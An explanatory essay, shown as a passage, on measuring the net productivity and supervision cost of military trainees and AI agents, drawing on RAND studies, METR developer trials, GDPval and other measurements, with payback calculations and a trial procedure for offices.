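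Trainees' scores on practical tests at technical school were related to the later cost of their training, but their written test scores had no clear relation to it. Schooling, aptitude and background together accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in cost that was not due to differences between supervisors. Adding the written score raised that to 28 per cent, while adding the practical score raised it to 42 per cent, and the aptitude test then added little. A sample of the work itself therefore seemed to be the better guide to how much supervision a trainee would need. This result is tentative, because the effect of the practical score halved and was no longer statistically significant with a simpler correction for differences between supervisors.

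### A survey of 48 occupations

RAND repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 1975, in the Enlisted Utilization Survey. RAND asked 27,000 people in their first enlistment to name their immediate supervisors, then asked those supervisors to estimate each person's net productivity as a share of the output of a journeyman with exactly four years' service. The questionnaire defined "net" as after accounting for the supervision the person needed. Supervisors gave estimates for four points: the person's first month at the first posting, the date of the survey, a year after that, and the end of four years' service.

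The 1975 survey improved on Gay's two dates by asking directly about a trainee's first month. The pilot had only estimated how far below zero a trainee stood on arrival, by extending the line backwards. *Productivity Profiles of First-Term Enlisted Personnel* (Haggstrom, Chow and Gay, 1984) used the survey answers to plot how productivity grew in 48 occupations (16 in the Army, 10 in the Navy and 22 in the Air Force).

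The survey produced usable ratings for 9,272 people, about a third of the number it began with. Fernandez (1987), in *Setting Personnel Strength Levels*, a report for the Congressional Budget Office, lists the reasons for dropping the others. Some supervisors had no reasonable basis for judging a person's whole first enlistment, some technical school graduates were working outside the trade they had trained for, and some records lacked necessary data. Other supervisors had not understood what relative net productivity meant. This misunderstanding matters to anyone who reuses the questionnaire, because a supervisor who misses the word "net" will report the trainee's own output without subtracting the output lost to supervision.

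Averaged across the Navy occupations, a four-year enlistment produced the equivalent of 2.28 years of a journeyman's work. The Center for Naval Analyses analyzed the same ratings with different statistical methods and got 2.34. Both teams relied on the same supervisors' answers, so the agreement supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the supervisors were right. Individual occupations ranged from about 1.8 to 2.8 journeyman-years. The Army's jobs seemed quicker to learn than those of the other two services, but the researchers' labels of high, medium and low skill did not clearly predict productivity.

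Even 2.3 years is slightly too high, because it counts the months of basic training and technical school as zero output when instructors' time makes them negative. Gay calculated that, for his mechanics, counting those months as minus 50 per cent would lower a man's average output over four years from about 62 per cent of a journeyman's to about 57 per cent.

Some outside evidence supports the general shape of these curves. Fernandez cites a study that used no ratings and instead measured how long major equipment on Navy ships was not fully working. In all but one of the occupations studied, the crew's experience was related to the time lost. This supports the link between experience and output but doesn't show how much supervision the newer sailors needed.

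### Timing separate tasks

Another RAND study, done for the Air Force in 1979, returned to hours as the measure. Twenty-four supervisors at two bases rated 90 technicians who maintained ground equipment for aircraft. For each task, the supervisors estimated how fast a technician worked and how much "check time" he needed, meaning the time a more senior person spent instructing and supervising him and checking his work.

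One of the tasks was the periodic inspection of equipment, which took the most experienced technicians an hour and technicians in the most junior group two and a half hours. Supervision added the equivalent of another half-hour of the junior technician's time, so he effectively needed three hours to do one hour's work. Accounting for supervision therefore lowered his output on this task from 40 to 33 per cent of a senior technician's.

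Data of this kind make it possible to calculate net productivity without asking anybody for a date. Let *p* be what the worker produces in an hour, as a share of the yardstick. Let *k* be the hours of other people's time that each hour of his work takes up, and *P* what those people would have produced in an hour. Then

net productivity = *p* − *kP*

Fernandez, who obtained the unpublished data, gives full figures for one task, as percentages of the productivity of technicians with about four years' service. The most junior technicians' productivity was 72 per cent, and each hour of their work needed about nine minutes of checking. The most experienced technicians' productivity was 141 per cent. If one of them did the checking, and would otherwise have been doing the same task, the lost output was 22 per cent, which reduced the junior's net productivity to 50 per cent. If the checker was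 only just senior to the four-year group, the loss was 17 per cent and the junior's net productivity was 55 per cent.

None of these technicians had negative net output, whereas Gay's mechanics did at first. The most junior group had served about a year on average, and by then the net output of Gay's mechanics was also positive. Check time also covers only the supervision of particular tasks, while Gay asked about all the work that others lost.

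### Where the figures can mislead

All three studies depend on supervisors' estimates, which vary widely from one supervisor to another. Among the 12 supervisors in Gay's analysis who had rated at least three men, one gave answers that implied an average training cost of about $2,500, and another about $12,200. Their trainees are very unlikely to have differed that much. Only one supervisor rated each man, so nobody could compare two supervisors' estimates for the same trainee.

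Gary Nelson devised a statistical correction for the pilot. It assumes that each supervisor judges his trainees correctly relative to one another, but on a scale with its own average and spread. Removing those differences between supervisors lets researchers test whether men with more schooling cost less to train. The correction cannot establish which supervisor's scale was right, so the averages of 4.9 and 16.8 months remain as uncertain as the answers they are based on.

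Many of the answers were also forecasts. Gay chose trainees who had been at the base for four to ten months and were not yet journeymen, so their supervisors had to predict when they would be. The supervisors in the larger survey also had to predict productivity a year ahead. RAND's 2005 review of the field, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, accepts both supervisors' ratings and scores on particular tasks as measures of productivity, but concludes that neither captures it in full.

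The straight line simplifies how trainees actually learn, though this may have little effect on the averages. When Gay tried a bent line instead, adding a third date at which the trainee matched the typical man in the unit, the average cost of training hardly changed.

A more serious problem comes from asking about a "typical" trainee, as earlier studies had. Gay asked supervisors about both a typical trainee and named men. Their answers implied a cost of $5,499 for the typical trainee and an average of $6,599 for the named men, which is 20 per cent more. Most of the named men's costs were near or below the average, but a few were very high. Gay attributes the gap to supervisors picturing the most common kind of trainee and giving too little weight to the few who take up far more time. With so few supervisors, the gap could also be due to chance.

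In the 1975 survey, by contrast, supervisors generally rated typical recruits as less productive than the particular people they had been asked about. They may have been generous towards people they knew, as Navy supervisors seem to have been in their official marks, or the exclusions may have left a better-than-average sample. Whatever the reason, a planner cannot simply add 20 per cent to an estimate for a typical worker. It is safer to measure named workers, and enough of them to include the few expensive ones.

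A junior worker's value also depends on which tasks he is given. In the ground equipment shops, experience made a large difference to inspections but a much smaller one to treating corrosion. A sensible manager gives juniors the corrosion work and keeps most of the inspections for seniors. In a shop run that way, giving every task equal weight when averaging a junior's performance would understate his value. The same average might overstate his value in a shop with few experienced people, where juniors have to do inspections too.

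To allow for this, Fernandez assigned tasks using linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation within fixed limits. The aim was to use as few people as possible to do the shop's work while still giving juniors enough difficult work to learn from. Under this allocation, the most experienced technicians were about 52 per cent more productive than those with four years' service. With the same technicians working at the same speeds, but no limits on who did what, the figure was about 82 per cent.

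Fernandez also ran into a problem with how the calculation treated supervision. In a simplified example with two grades of technician, the senior grade at first came out only 92 per cent as productive as the junior one. The calculation had required every senior technician to spend at least 30 per cent of his time supervising, and counted that time as producing nothing. Each senior who joined the shop therefore added to the total supervision, even if he replaced people who needed it. Holding the total hours of supervision fixed raised the figure to 131 per cent. Supervision should be counted against the workers who cause it. Some of a supervisor's duties, such as writing annual evaluations, have little to do with any particular task.

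Adding up individuals has limits of its own, since the weakest member of a tank crew may decide how well the whole crew performs.

### A procedure for any supervised worker

RAND's *Specialty Training and the Performance of First-Term Enlisted Personnel*, a follow-up to the pilot, requires a reliable measure of performance to be net rather than gross, to cover a period of time, and to come from specific individuals. The steps below meet those conditions and draw on all three studies.

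1. Choose the yardstick. Set the output of a fully competent person in the same job at 100 per cent, and describe that competence so that two supervisors would recognise the same person by it.

2. Pick particular workers, either all of them or a random sample, and keep those who fail or leave in the count.

3. List the tasks each one really does and the hours spent on each.

4. For each task, record the worker's output per hour as a share of the yardstick (*p*). Count only work that somebody uses.

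5. Record how much of other people's time each hour of that work takes up (*k*), including instruction, checking and repair. Note who those people are and what they would have produced in an hour (*P*).

6. Calculate *p* − *kP* for each task and average the results, weighted by the hours in step 3. For the trainee clerk in his first days, *p* is 0.375, *k* is 0.44 and *P* is 1, which gives about −0.06.

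7. Repeat the measurement until the figure settles. Where timing the work is impractical, ask Gay's two questions, preferably after both dates have passed. Have a second supervisor answer independently for some of the same workers.

8. Multiply net productivity by the worth of a fully competent person's output, and subtract what the worker costs to employ or run. Then subtract the cost of errors that got past the supervisor, which need an estimate of their own because the supervisor did not see them. Average over all the workers, and look at the most expensive ones separately before deciding anything about the group.

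## Whether early supervision is repaid later

A new mechanic who lowers his unit's output for five months may still be worth taking on, because he can then do years of useful work. Gay, following the economist Gary Becker, treated the early loss as an investment. In Becker's theory of human capital, an employer who trains someone gives up output now for a more productive worker later. The training is worthwhile if the later gains exceed the early costs, with both discounted to the same date.

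### The first enlistment as an investment

Gay drew up such an account for the 64 aircraft mechanics in his main analysis.

| Item | Average per airman |
|---|---|
| Basic training, with travel to it and to technical school | $1,414 |
| Technical school | $3,161 |
| Travel to the first posting | $599 |
| Training on the job | $6,599 |
| **Total invested** | **$11,773** |
| Returned during the first enlistment | $4,194 |
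| **Investment not yet recovered** | **$7,579** |

The Air Force's return on training was the amount by which the value of an airman's net output exceeded his pay in the later months of his enlistment. By the end of four years, the Air Force had recovered about 36 cents of each dollar it spent on training. Training on the job had cost twice as much as technical school.

An airman who served the full four years still did about two and a half years of journeyman's work, after subtracting the supervision he needed. Because of the shortfall, this work cost more than the same amount from men in their second enlistment would have. But the Air Force could not staff itself entirely with second-term mechanics, because each of them had to serve a first term.

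Gay thought his estimate of the return was probably too low. He left out any return after the first enlistment, though men who stayed on probably repaid more. He also valued a journeyman's work at second-term pay, but Gay and Nelson calculated that keeping one more experienced man cost about 1.4 times that. Using the higher figure adds roughly $350 a month to the value of a journeyman's work. An airman spent about 26 months of his first enlistment as a journeyman, so the difference comes to some $9,000 before discounting, about enough to cover the shortfall. Whether a first enlistment paid for itself therefore depends heavily on what a trained mechanic was worth, which nobody had measured directly.

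Early departures, by contrast, lower the return. Gay reduced the expected output of a first enlistment from 2.5 to 2.1 years of journeyman's work to allow for men who left before their four years were up. His averages imply that early leavers shortened the typical period of service by about five months, and that nearly all the lost time would have been at full productivity. The worst time to lose a man was about 13 months after he joined his unit, when the Air Force had made its whole investment in him and his net output was just beginning to cover his pay.

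### Moving cost from the school to the workplace

In 2003 the Air Force's leaders asked for a study of cutting every specialty's training course by one day a year for three years. The study did not consider how the cuts would affect the units that received the graduates. RAND examined that question in *Finding the Balance Between Schoolhouse and On-the-Job Training* (2007).

A shorter training course needs fewer instructors and gets recruits to their units sooner. But they arrive knowing less, so they spend longer learning at work, make more mistakes and take up more of their supervisors' time. Each supervisor also has a larger number of inexperienced people to look after. The school's budget falls, but no budget records the extra burden on the units.

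To estimate this effect, RAND surveyed senior enlisted staff in seven specialties. It asked how productive airmen were at different stages, what the staff would add to or drop from the course, and how each change would affect new graduates. In special-purpose vehicle maintenance, a workforce of 4,357 did the work of about 3,700 fully effective people. Ten more days of school would raise that to about 3,850, or 4 per cent more work, and raise total costs by 0.3 per cent. The Air Force could instead get the original amount of work from about 150 fewer people and lower the total cost from $305 million to $293 million. Beyond ten days the gain disappeared, because the extra time away from the workplace outweighed the benefit of better preparation.

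A longer course lowered the cost per unit of work in five of the seven specialties. The exceptions were two kinds of cryptologic linguist, whose training already took more than a year. Their senior colleagues thought the school could drop some material with little loss.

The estimated gains are probably too large. Each respondent proposed a favourite change and then estimated its benefit. RAND acknowledged this bias and tried to offset it by using the low end of its estimates. Only about a third of those surveyed replied. However, the calculation left out supervisors' time, and including it would probably have strengthened the case for better-prepared graduates. *The Cost of Producing New Airmen Can Be Reduced* (Manacapilli, Bailey and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the same work, puts the cost of workplace training across the Air Force at $1.4 billion a year, about twice the cost of the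 schools. That rough figure is based on an earlier estimate for aircraft maintenance jobs, which did include trainers' time. Decisions about courses did not take this cost into account.

Studies that counted supervision differ in how strongly they favour school over on-the-job training. RAND describes a 1971 study by Weiher and Horowitz that found school cheaper than training entirely on the job in 37 of 39 Navy occupations. That result depended on estimates of supervisors' time. A later Navy comparison favoured school in only four of seven occupations.

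An office that uses an AI agent makes a similar choice when it decides how much to prepare. Writing instructions and building automatic tests is like schooling, and correcting drafts is like training on the job. An office that prepares too little will probably spend more time on review, although some preparation will take more time than it saves.

### What can repay the supervision of an agent

Correcting an agent's work saves time later only if the correction carries over to later tasks. If an experienced clerk explains to a trainee that he has misread a credit note, he will usually remember without her doing anything more. If she corrects the same mistake in an agent's draft, the agent may repeat it in the next one, because it may begin each task with only its instructions and whatever notes or files the office has given it. What it retains depends on how the office has set it up.

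The clerk can make the correction last by adding a rule about credit notes to the agent's standing instructions. A short program that compares every amount in a draft with the accounts and flags any that differ may be better still, because it would work whichever model wrote the draft. It would also shorten the search for errors, so it could save as much time as it took to build even if the agent never improved.

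The office could also store corrected drafts for the agent to consult, or use them to train the model further. This is the closest equivalent to a recruit learning on the job, but it will also preserve the reviewer's mistakes. The office can test whether it works by counting how often the same kind of defect returns after correction. If the count does not fall, the office will have to keep spending time on corrections.

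The agent's greatest advantage over a recruit is that its instructions can be copied. The Air Force had to invest the $11,773 in every airman, whereas a company can write one set of instructions and use it in fifty offices, which cuts the set-up cost per office to a fiftieth. But copying doesn't reduce the time a person spends checking each draft. If the average draft takes more time to check than it saves, fifty offices will lose fifty times as much time as one.

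Falling AI prices help less than one might expect. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The annual fall is about 75-fold when a level of performance is new and less than fivefold two years later. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

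In one of their examples, the cost of answering a hard science question to a given standard fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. The saving per question equals only about 36 seconds' pay for a clerk who earns $30 an hour. It matters more on long tasks, which may use far more computing, and it can make extra automatic checks affordable.

Better models can cut the time spent on repairs, but earlier supervision doesn't produce that gain, since a company that had waited would get the same model without having spent hours supervising the old one. The prospect of a better model is a reason to put effort into things that will outlast the current one, such as tests, and to be wary of elaborate instructions written around the current model's weaknesses.

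A new model can also make the reviewers' experience obsolete. After several hundred drafts, a clerk knows where the agent tends to go wrong and looks there first. The next model may make fewer errors but in different places, so the old record of errors no longer describes it. Building such a record can take a lot of checking. Lijo estimates how much, using the repair time and downstream cost from the invoice example and a search time of five minutes. An office would have to check 352 drafts and find every one clean to be 95 per cent confident that further checking was not worthwhile, and it would have to start again with a new model.

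A recruit trained as a mechanic can later train others, a benefit that mostly falls outside Gay's account because it usually comes after the first enlistment. Reviewing an agent's work has no equivalent benefit, since it does not turn the agent into a future supervisor. If the agent takes over the tasks on which trainees used to learn, the office may later run short of people who can check its work.

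### How far the comparison with recruits holds

Supervision is easy to overlook in both cases, because neither a school's budget nor the bill for an AI service includes the hours experienced people spend correcting the work. Its cost also depends on the job, even within one trade at one base. Gay found that on-the-job training cost an average of $6,718 for mechanics on the flight line and $5,499 for those in the inspection section, though the second figure comes from only ten men. Similarly, an AI agent may save time on routine invoice queries but lose time on disputed ones.

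The cost of supervising an agent may also be skewed, as the cost of training the mechanics was. Most drafts might need a few minutes of review, while an occasional one might take an afternoon. An office that bases its estimate on the typical draft would then underestimate the cost of supervision.

The comparison with recruits is much weaker for predicting what a worker can do. Aptitude tests work for recruits because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. An agent's abilities can be more uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors and invented facts.

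Even broad scores can point to the wrong model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The two models at the top of the index in November 2026 were among those that fell short in Hong's test on Epoch's own work.

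Copies of an agent are also likely to share their mistakes. If fifty clerks each have an independent one-in-fifty chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule, on average one will get it wrong, and a colleague may well notice. If fifty copies of one agent have the same chance of misunderstanding it together, usually none will, but one time in fifty they all will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but it is far more likely that all fifty will be wrong at once. Using another copy as the checker may not help, since it could misread the rule in the same way. However, one correction to the shared instructions may fix all fifty.

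The faster an agent works, the more times it can repeat a mistake before anyone checks its work. The trainee clerk who answered six queries a day could send at most six wrong answers before his colleague checked them the next morning. An agent could send hundreds in that time if nobody limited how many it sent.

A company can also stop using an agent almost at once, whereas the Air Force enlisted mechanics for four years. If a two-week trial fails, the company loses only the set-up work and the hours of review. Recruits reliably improve with practice, so it made sense for the Air Force to wait 13 months for a mechanic's work to cover his pay. A company has little reason to wait that long for an agent unless it can identify something that will make the agent better.

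The military also owed recruits proper training, fair treatment and reasonable care for their safety, even if they never repaid the cost, because it took years of their lives, in some cases under compulsion. A company deciding whether to keep an agent has to think mainly of the customers and staff affected by the agent's errors.

### A payback calculation

Let *F* be the hours spent setting an agent up, including any net loss in the first weeks while the office is still correcting the instructions. Let *s* be the net saving in hours per week after that, with supervision and the cost of escaped defects already subtracted. If the office replaces the agent after *N* weeks, then

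payback time = *F* ÷ *s*

total gain = *sN* − *F*

The periods are short enough to ignore discounting. The payback time has a meaning only if *s* is positive.

Suppose an accounts office spends 160 hours writing instructions, building tests and checking trial drafts. Once the agent is running, each invoice answer takes 12 minutes less than one written by hand, all costs included, and the office expects to replace the model after 26 weeks. These figures and the variations below are invented.

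| Case | Net saving per week | Payback time | Total after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office, 100 queries a week | 20 hours | 8 weeks | gain of 360 hours |
| One office, 15 queries a week | 3 hours | 53 weeks | loss of 82 hours |
| Ten small offices sharing one set-up, 150 queries a week in all | 30 hours | just over 5 weeks | gain of 620 hours |
| One office, 100 queries a week, each taking 2 minutes longer than by hand | loss of 3.3 hours | never | loss of 247 hours |

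The small office makes a net loss with the same agent that gives the large one a net gain. Sharing the set-up among the ten offices removes that loss if they work alike enough to use the same instructions. In the last case, more queries would increase the loss.

An office usually has to guess when its model will be replaced. If the large office thinks the model is equally likely to last 4 weeks or 48, the average is still 26 weeks and the expected gain is still 360 hours. But there is an even chance that the model will be replaced after 4 weeks, leaving the office with a net loss of 80 hours. The Air Force faced the same kind of risk with men who left early.

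The net saving depends heavily on how much of the set-up can be reused when the model changes. Suppose the large office has to change models every 13 weeks, and the agent saves 1,040 hours a year before set-up time is subtracted. If nothing can be reused, the office sets up four times at 160 hours each, which leaves a net saving of 400 hours. If the tests and most of the instructions can be reused, the first set-up still takes 160 hours but each of the three later ones takes only 60, which leaves a net saving of 700 hours.

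An office that can choose when to change models should redo this calculation for each new one. If a new model would save one more minute per answer, the large office would gain an hour and 40 minutes a week. It would then take 36 weeks to recover the 60 hours spent on the change, so the office would do better to stay with the old model unless it expected to keep the new one for longer than that.

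## Measuring the time an AI agent saves and the supervision it uses

The payback calculation assumed that the office knew how many minutes the agent saved on each answer. An office can measure this by running a trial on its own work and randomly choosing which tasks go to the agent.

1. Choose a unit of finished work that somebody uses. For invoice queries, that is an answer sent to a supplier, not a draft.

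2. List the tasks before anyone knows which ones will go to the agent, and have a clerk estimate how long each would take by hand.

3. Assign half the tasks at random to clerks working alone and half to clerks working with the agent. Keep each task in its original group, even if the clerk gives up on the agent and writes the answer alone.

4. Time the clerk's work on each task from start to hand-over. With the agent, record instructing, waiting, checking and repairing separately.

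5. Mix the finished answers together and have someone who does not know which group they came from look for defects.

6. Compare the groups' average times and the shares of their answers that contain defects.

Waiting counts only when it keeps the clerk from other work. Recording the four kinds of time separately helps the office decide what to fix. If instructing takes longest, a template may help. If checking takes longest, the agent could link each figure to its source. Clerks who have never used the agent should practise first, or the trial will partly measure how long they take to learn it.

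### Two results from one trial

Lijo defines the results of such a trial as follows.

time saved = 1 − (average time per task with the agent ÷ average time per task without it)

excess escaped defects = share of finished work with a defect when using the agent − the same share without it

Suppose clerks write 100 answers alone, averaging 30 minutes each, and 100 with the agent, averaging 21 minutes each. The auditor finds a defect in one of the answers written alone and in three of those written with the agent. The agent saves 30 per cent of the clerks' time, and the excess escaped defects are 2 percentage points. The excess can be negative, because an agent may catch mistakes that a clerk would have made.

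A trial of this size may be large enough to measure the time saved, but it is too small to compare defect rates reliably, because a difference between one defect and three could easily be due to chance. The office would have to audit about 770 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between defect rates of 1 and 3 per cent.

If the agent saves time and adds no defects, or takes more time and removes none, the office does not need to weigh time against defects. In other cases it has to decide how many minutes an escaped defect is worth. Lijo cites a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 per cent higher on reasoning but took about two minutes longer per case, so measuring time alone would have made using GPT-4 look like a failure.

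### Why to divide the averages

Lijo defines time saved using the ratio of two averages. Many people would instead average the ratios for each task, which can give the opposite answer. Here is an example with two invented tasks.

| Task | By hand | With the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine query | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.50 |
| Disputed invoice | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 minutes | 75 minutes | 0.68 |

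The average of the two ratios is 1.05, which suggests that the agent makes work 5 per cent slower. But the office spent 75 minutes instead of 110, so the ratio of the average times shows a saving of 32 per cent. Many studies report the geometric mean of the ratios, which here shows a saving of 5 per cent. All three are calculated correctly, so a claim about time saved means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. A manager usually wants to know how many hours the agent freed, and only the ratio of averages measures that, because it gives long tasks more weight.

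Averaging ratios is also difficult in practice because it requires timing each task both with and without the agent, and a clerk who has already solved a query cannot then solve it as if it were new. A trial that assigns each task to one group can measure average times, but not how much time the agent saved on any particular task.

### How review limits the gain

When a person reviews every draft, the review limits how much time an agent can save. If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its draft take *P*, *L* and *V* minutes, the work can go at most *H* ÷ (*P* + *L* + *V*) times as fast. In the invoice example, the task takes the clerk 30 minutes by hand. With the agent, she spends six minutes instructing it and waiting. If checking takes another 12 minutes, she can work at most 30 ÷ 18, or about 1.7, times as fast, even if every draft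 is perfect.

OpenAI's GDPval tasks show how far this limit can fall below an advertised speed. Lijo quotes OpenAI's announcement that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure covers the time a model takes to produce a draft. *GDPval*, the paper behind the announcement (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also calculates the result when an expert reviews the draft and does the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. It counts a draft as good enough only when graders preferred it to an expert's own work, which it calls a win.

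| Model (all from 2024 or 2025) | Win rate | Speed-up, draft only | Speed-up, one try then redo | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts faster than the other models, but it was the only one that increased the expert's working time. With one try per task, the expert's average time per task rose from 404 minutes to about 464, because the expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft and still did seven tasks in eight by hand. Reviewing a draft took about 27 per cent as long as doing the task by hand, so one try saves time only if the expert can use more than about 27 per cent of the drafts.

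With GPT-5, one try cut the average to about 360 minutes. The savings in money were slightly larger, at 1.18 times cheaper for one try and 1.63 times cheaper for repeated tries.

These estimates are probably too low for GPT-5, because they assume that the expert starts again whenever a draft fails to win. Lijo instead lets the time needed to fix a failed draft range from zero to a full redo, so one try makes the work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast. Other experts' ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts in the GDPval paper suggest where in that range the answer might lie. Only about 29 per cent of those ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but weaker than the expert's work". If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest as they were, the average time would be about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast as working by hand.

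Newer models produce better drafts than GPT-5. But if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, and would need 404 minutes to do the task without the model, the work can go at most about 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109).

Both timings are rough. Experts reported their own task times, though colleagues checked them. For the review time, software recorded how long graders took when they first graded a task. Graders compared two or more pieces of work, which may take longer than reading one draft, but they did not have to find every error. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the review that a person's own work normally gets. If a supervisor would spend the same 109 minutes on that, the ceiling rises to 513 ÷ 109, or 4.7. The calculation also does not account for catastrophic mistakes, although about 3 per cent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts were "catastrophic".

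Newer measurements show gains well below that ceiling. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared experts working alone with experts using AI on the same 220 tasks. The recorded times included prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts using AI took about 23 per cent less time, so they were about 1.3 times as fast.

An agent's speed is a poor guide to how much usable work it produces. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on the workpapers that auditors prepare. For accounts payable, the agents took a median of 9 minutes on work estimated at four to six hours by hand, and 68 per cent of their workpapers passed a strict check. For accounts receivable, they took 12 minutes on work estimated at six to ten hours, and 4 per cent passed. The speed-up was similar in both cases, but an auditor would have had to correct nearly every receivables workpaper.

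### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran a trial in early 2025 that followed most of the steps above. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 issues (bugs to fix or features to add) from their own projects and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools on each issue. Issues took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI tools.

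The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial, forecasts of the speed-up ranged from 24 to 40 per cent, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, and afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points about work they had done themselves, so a company should not rely on asking its staff how much time an agent saves.

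Lijo reproduced the 19 per cent from METR's public data, then divided the average time with AI by the average time without it, which gave a slowdown of 24 per cent. The second figure is higher because times with AI were more spread out, and a few very slow issues raise an average more than a geometric mean. Both figures are adjusted for how long the developers expected each issue to take. Without that adjustment the slowdown is 34 per cent, because the issues in the AI group happened to be longer, at 116 minutes by the developers' forecasts compared with 106 in the other group. An office that skips the estimates in step 2 cannot correct for such a difference.

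The trial also had only sixteen developers, and issues handled by the same person are not independent, since some people work well with AI and others badly. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower. Lijo used a method better suited to small groups and found an interval that just included no effect. Lijo calculated that a trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of about 25 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a 10 per cent effect, METR would need about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers.

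Although AI slowed developers down on average, it may still have helped on most issues. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3 per cent of them or as many as 82 per cent. The trial provides even less evidence about errors. Its nearest measure is the time developers spent on fixes after a reviewer had looked at their code, which averaged 14.9 minutes per issue with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

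METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (METR, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), put the saving at 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' forecasts may therefore help to identify suitable tasks, even though they were poor predictions of how much time AI would save.

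METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed the work where AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

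An accounts office can avoid part of this problem by taking queries from the incoming queue, so that clerks cannot choose which ones enter the trial. Several agents running at once are harder to deal with. One solution is to randomly assign whole days to work with or without agents, and compare the hours worked per finished answer. The hours on days with agents might then include the time lost in switching between them, which task-by-task records can miss.

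METR has also tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared that with the time its staff had spent. By this estimate, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code, depending on the person.

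METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. The model usually estimated longer times than people did, and the sessions leave out all the work for which staff chose not to use the agent. The count of human time also has a serious gap for anyone who wants to measure supervision. METR added up the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message, so half an hour spent silently reading the agent's code might not count at all.

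### How the answer changes with the unit counted

All these studies measured time. A company can also count what its people produce, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated how output changed as developers adopted three generations of AI tools, the last of which was agents that work unattended.

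| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3× |

A manager would measure a 180 per cent rise in output by counting commits, but only a 30 per cent rise by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. More code adds little if people cannot complete those steps fast enough.

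They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, by very different amounts across the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

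The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, and checked that tools without AI did not produce the same pattern. Releases are also an imperfect unit, because one may contain more improvements than another. The study measured output per developer, not per hour, so it cannot show how much of the day developers spent supervising.

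Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate useful work from the amount of code produced (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and nothing else they do got faster, then under a standard economic model their total output would be 2.8 times what it was, the square root of eight. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to around 2. Others at METR disagree with the model, but on any of these assumptions, counting lines of code greatly exaggerates the gain.

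An accounts office could make the same mistake by counting drafts. An agent might triple the number of drafts while the number of queries settled each week hardly changes, because each answer still has to wait for a clerk to check it. It would be better to count the queries settled without the supplier writing back.

### What to compare the agent with

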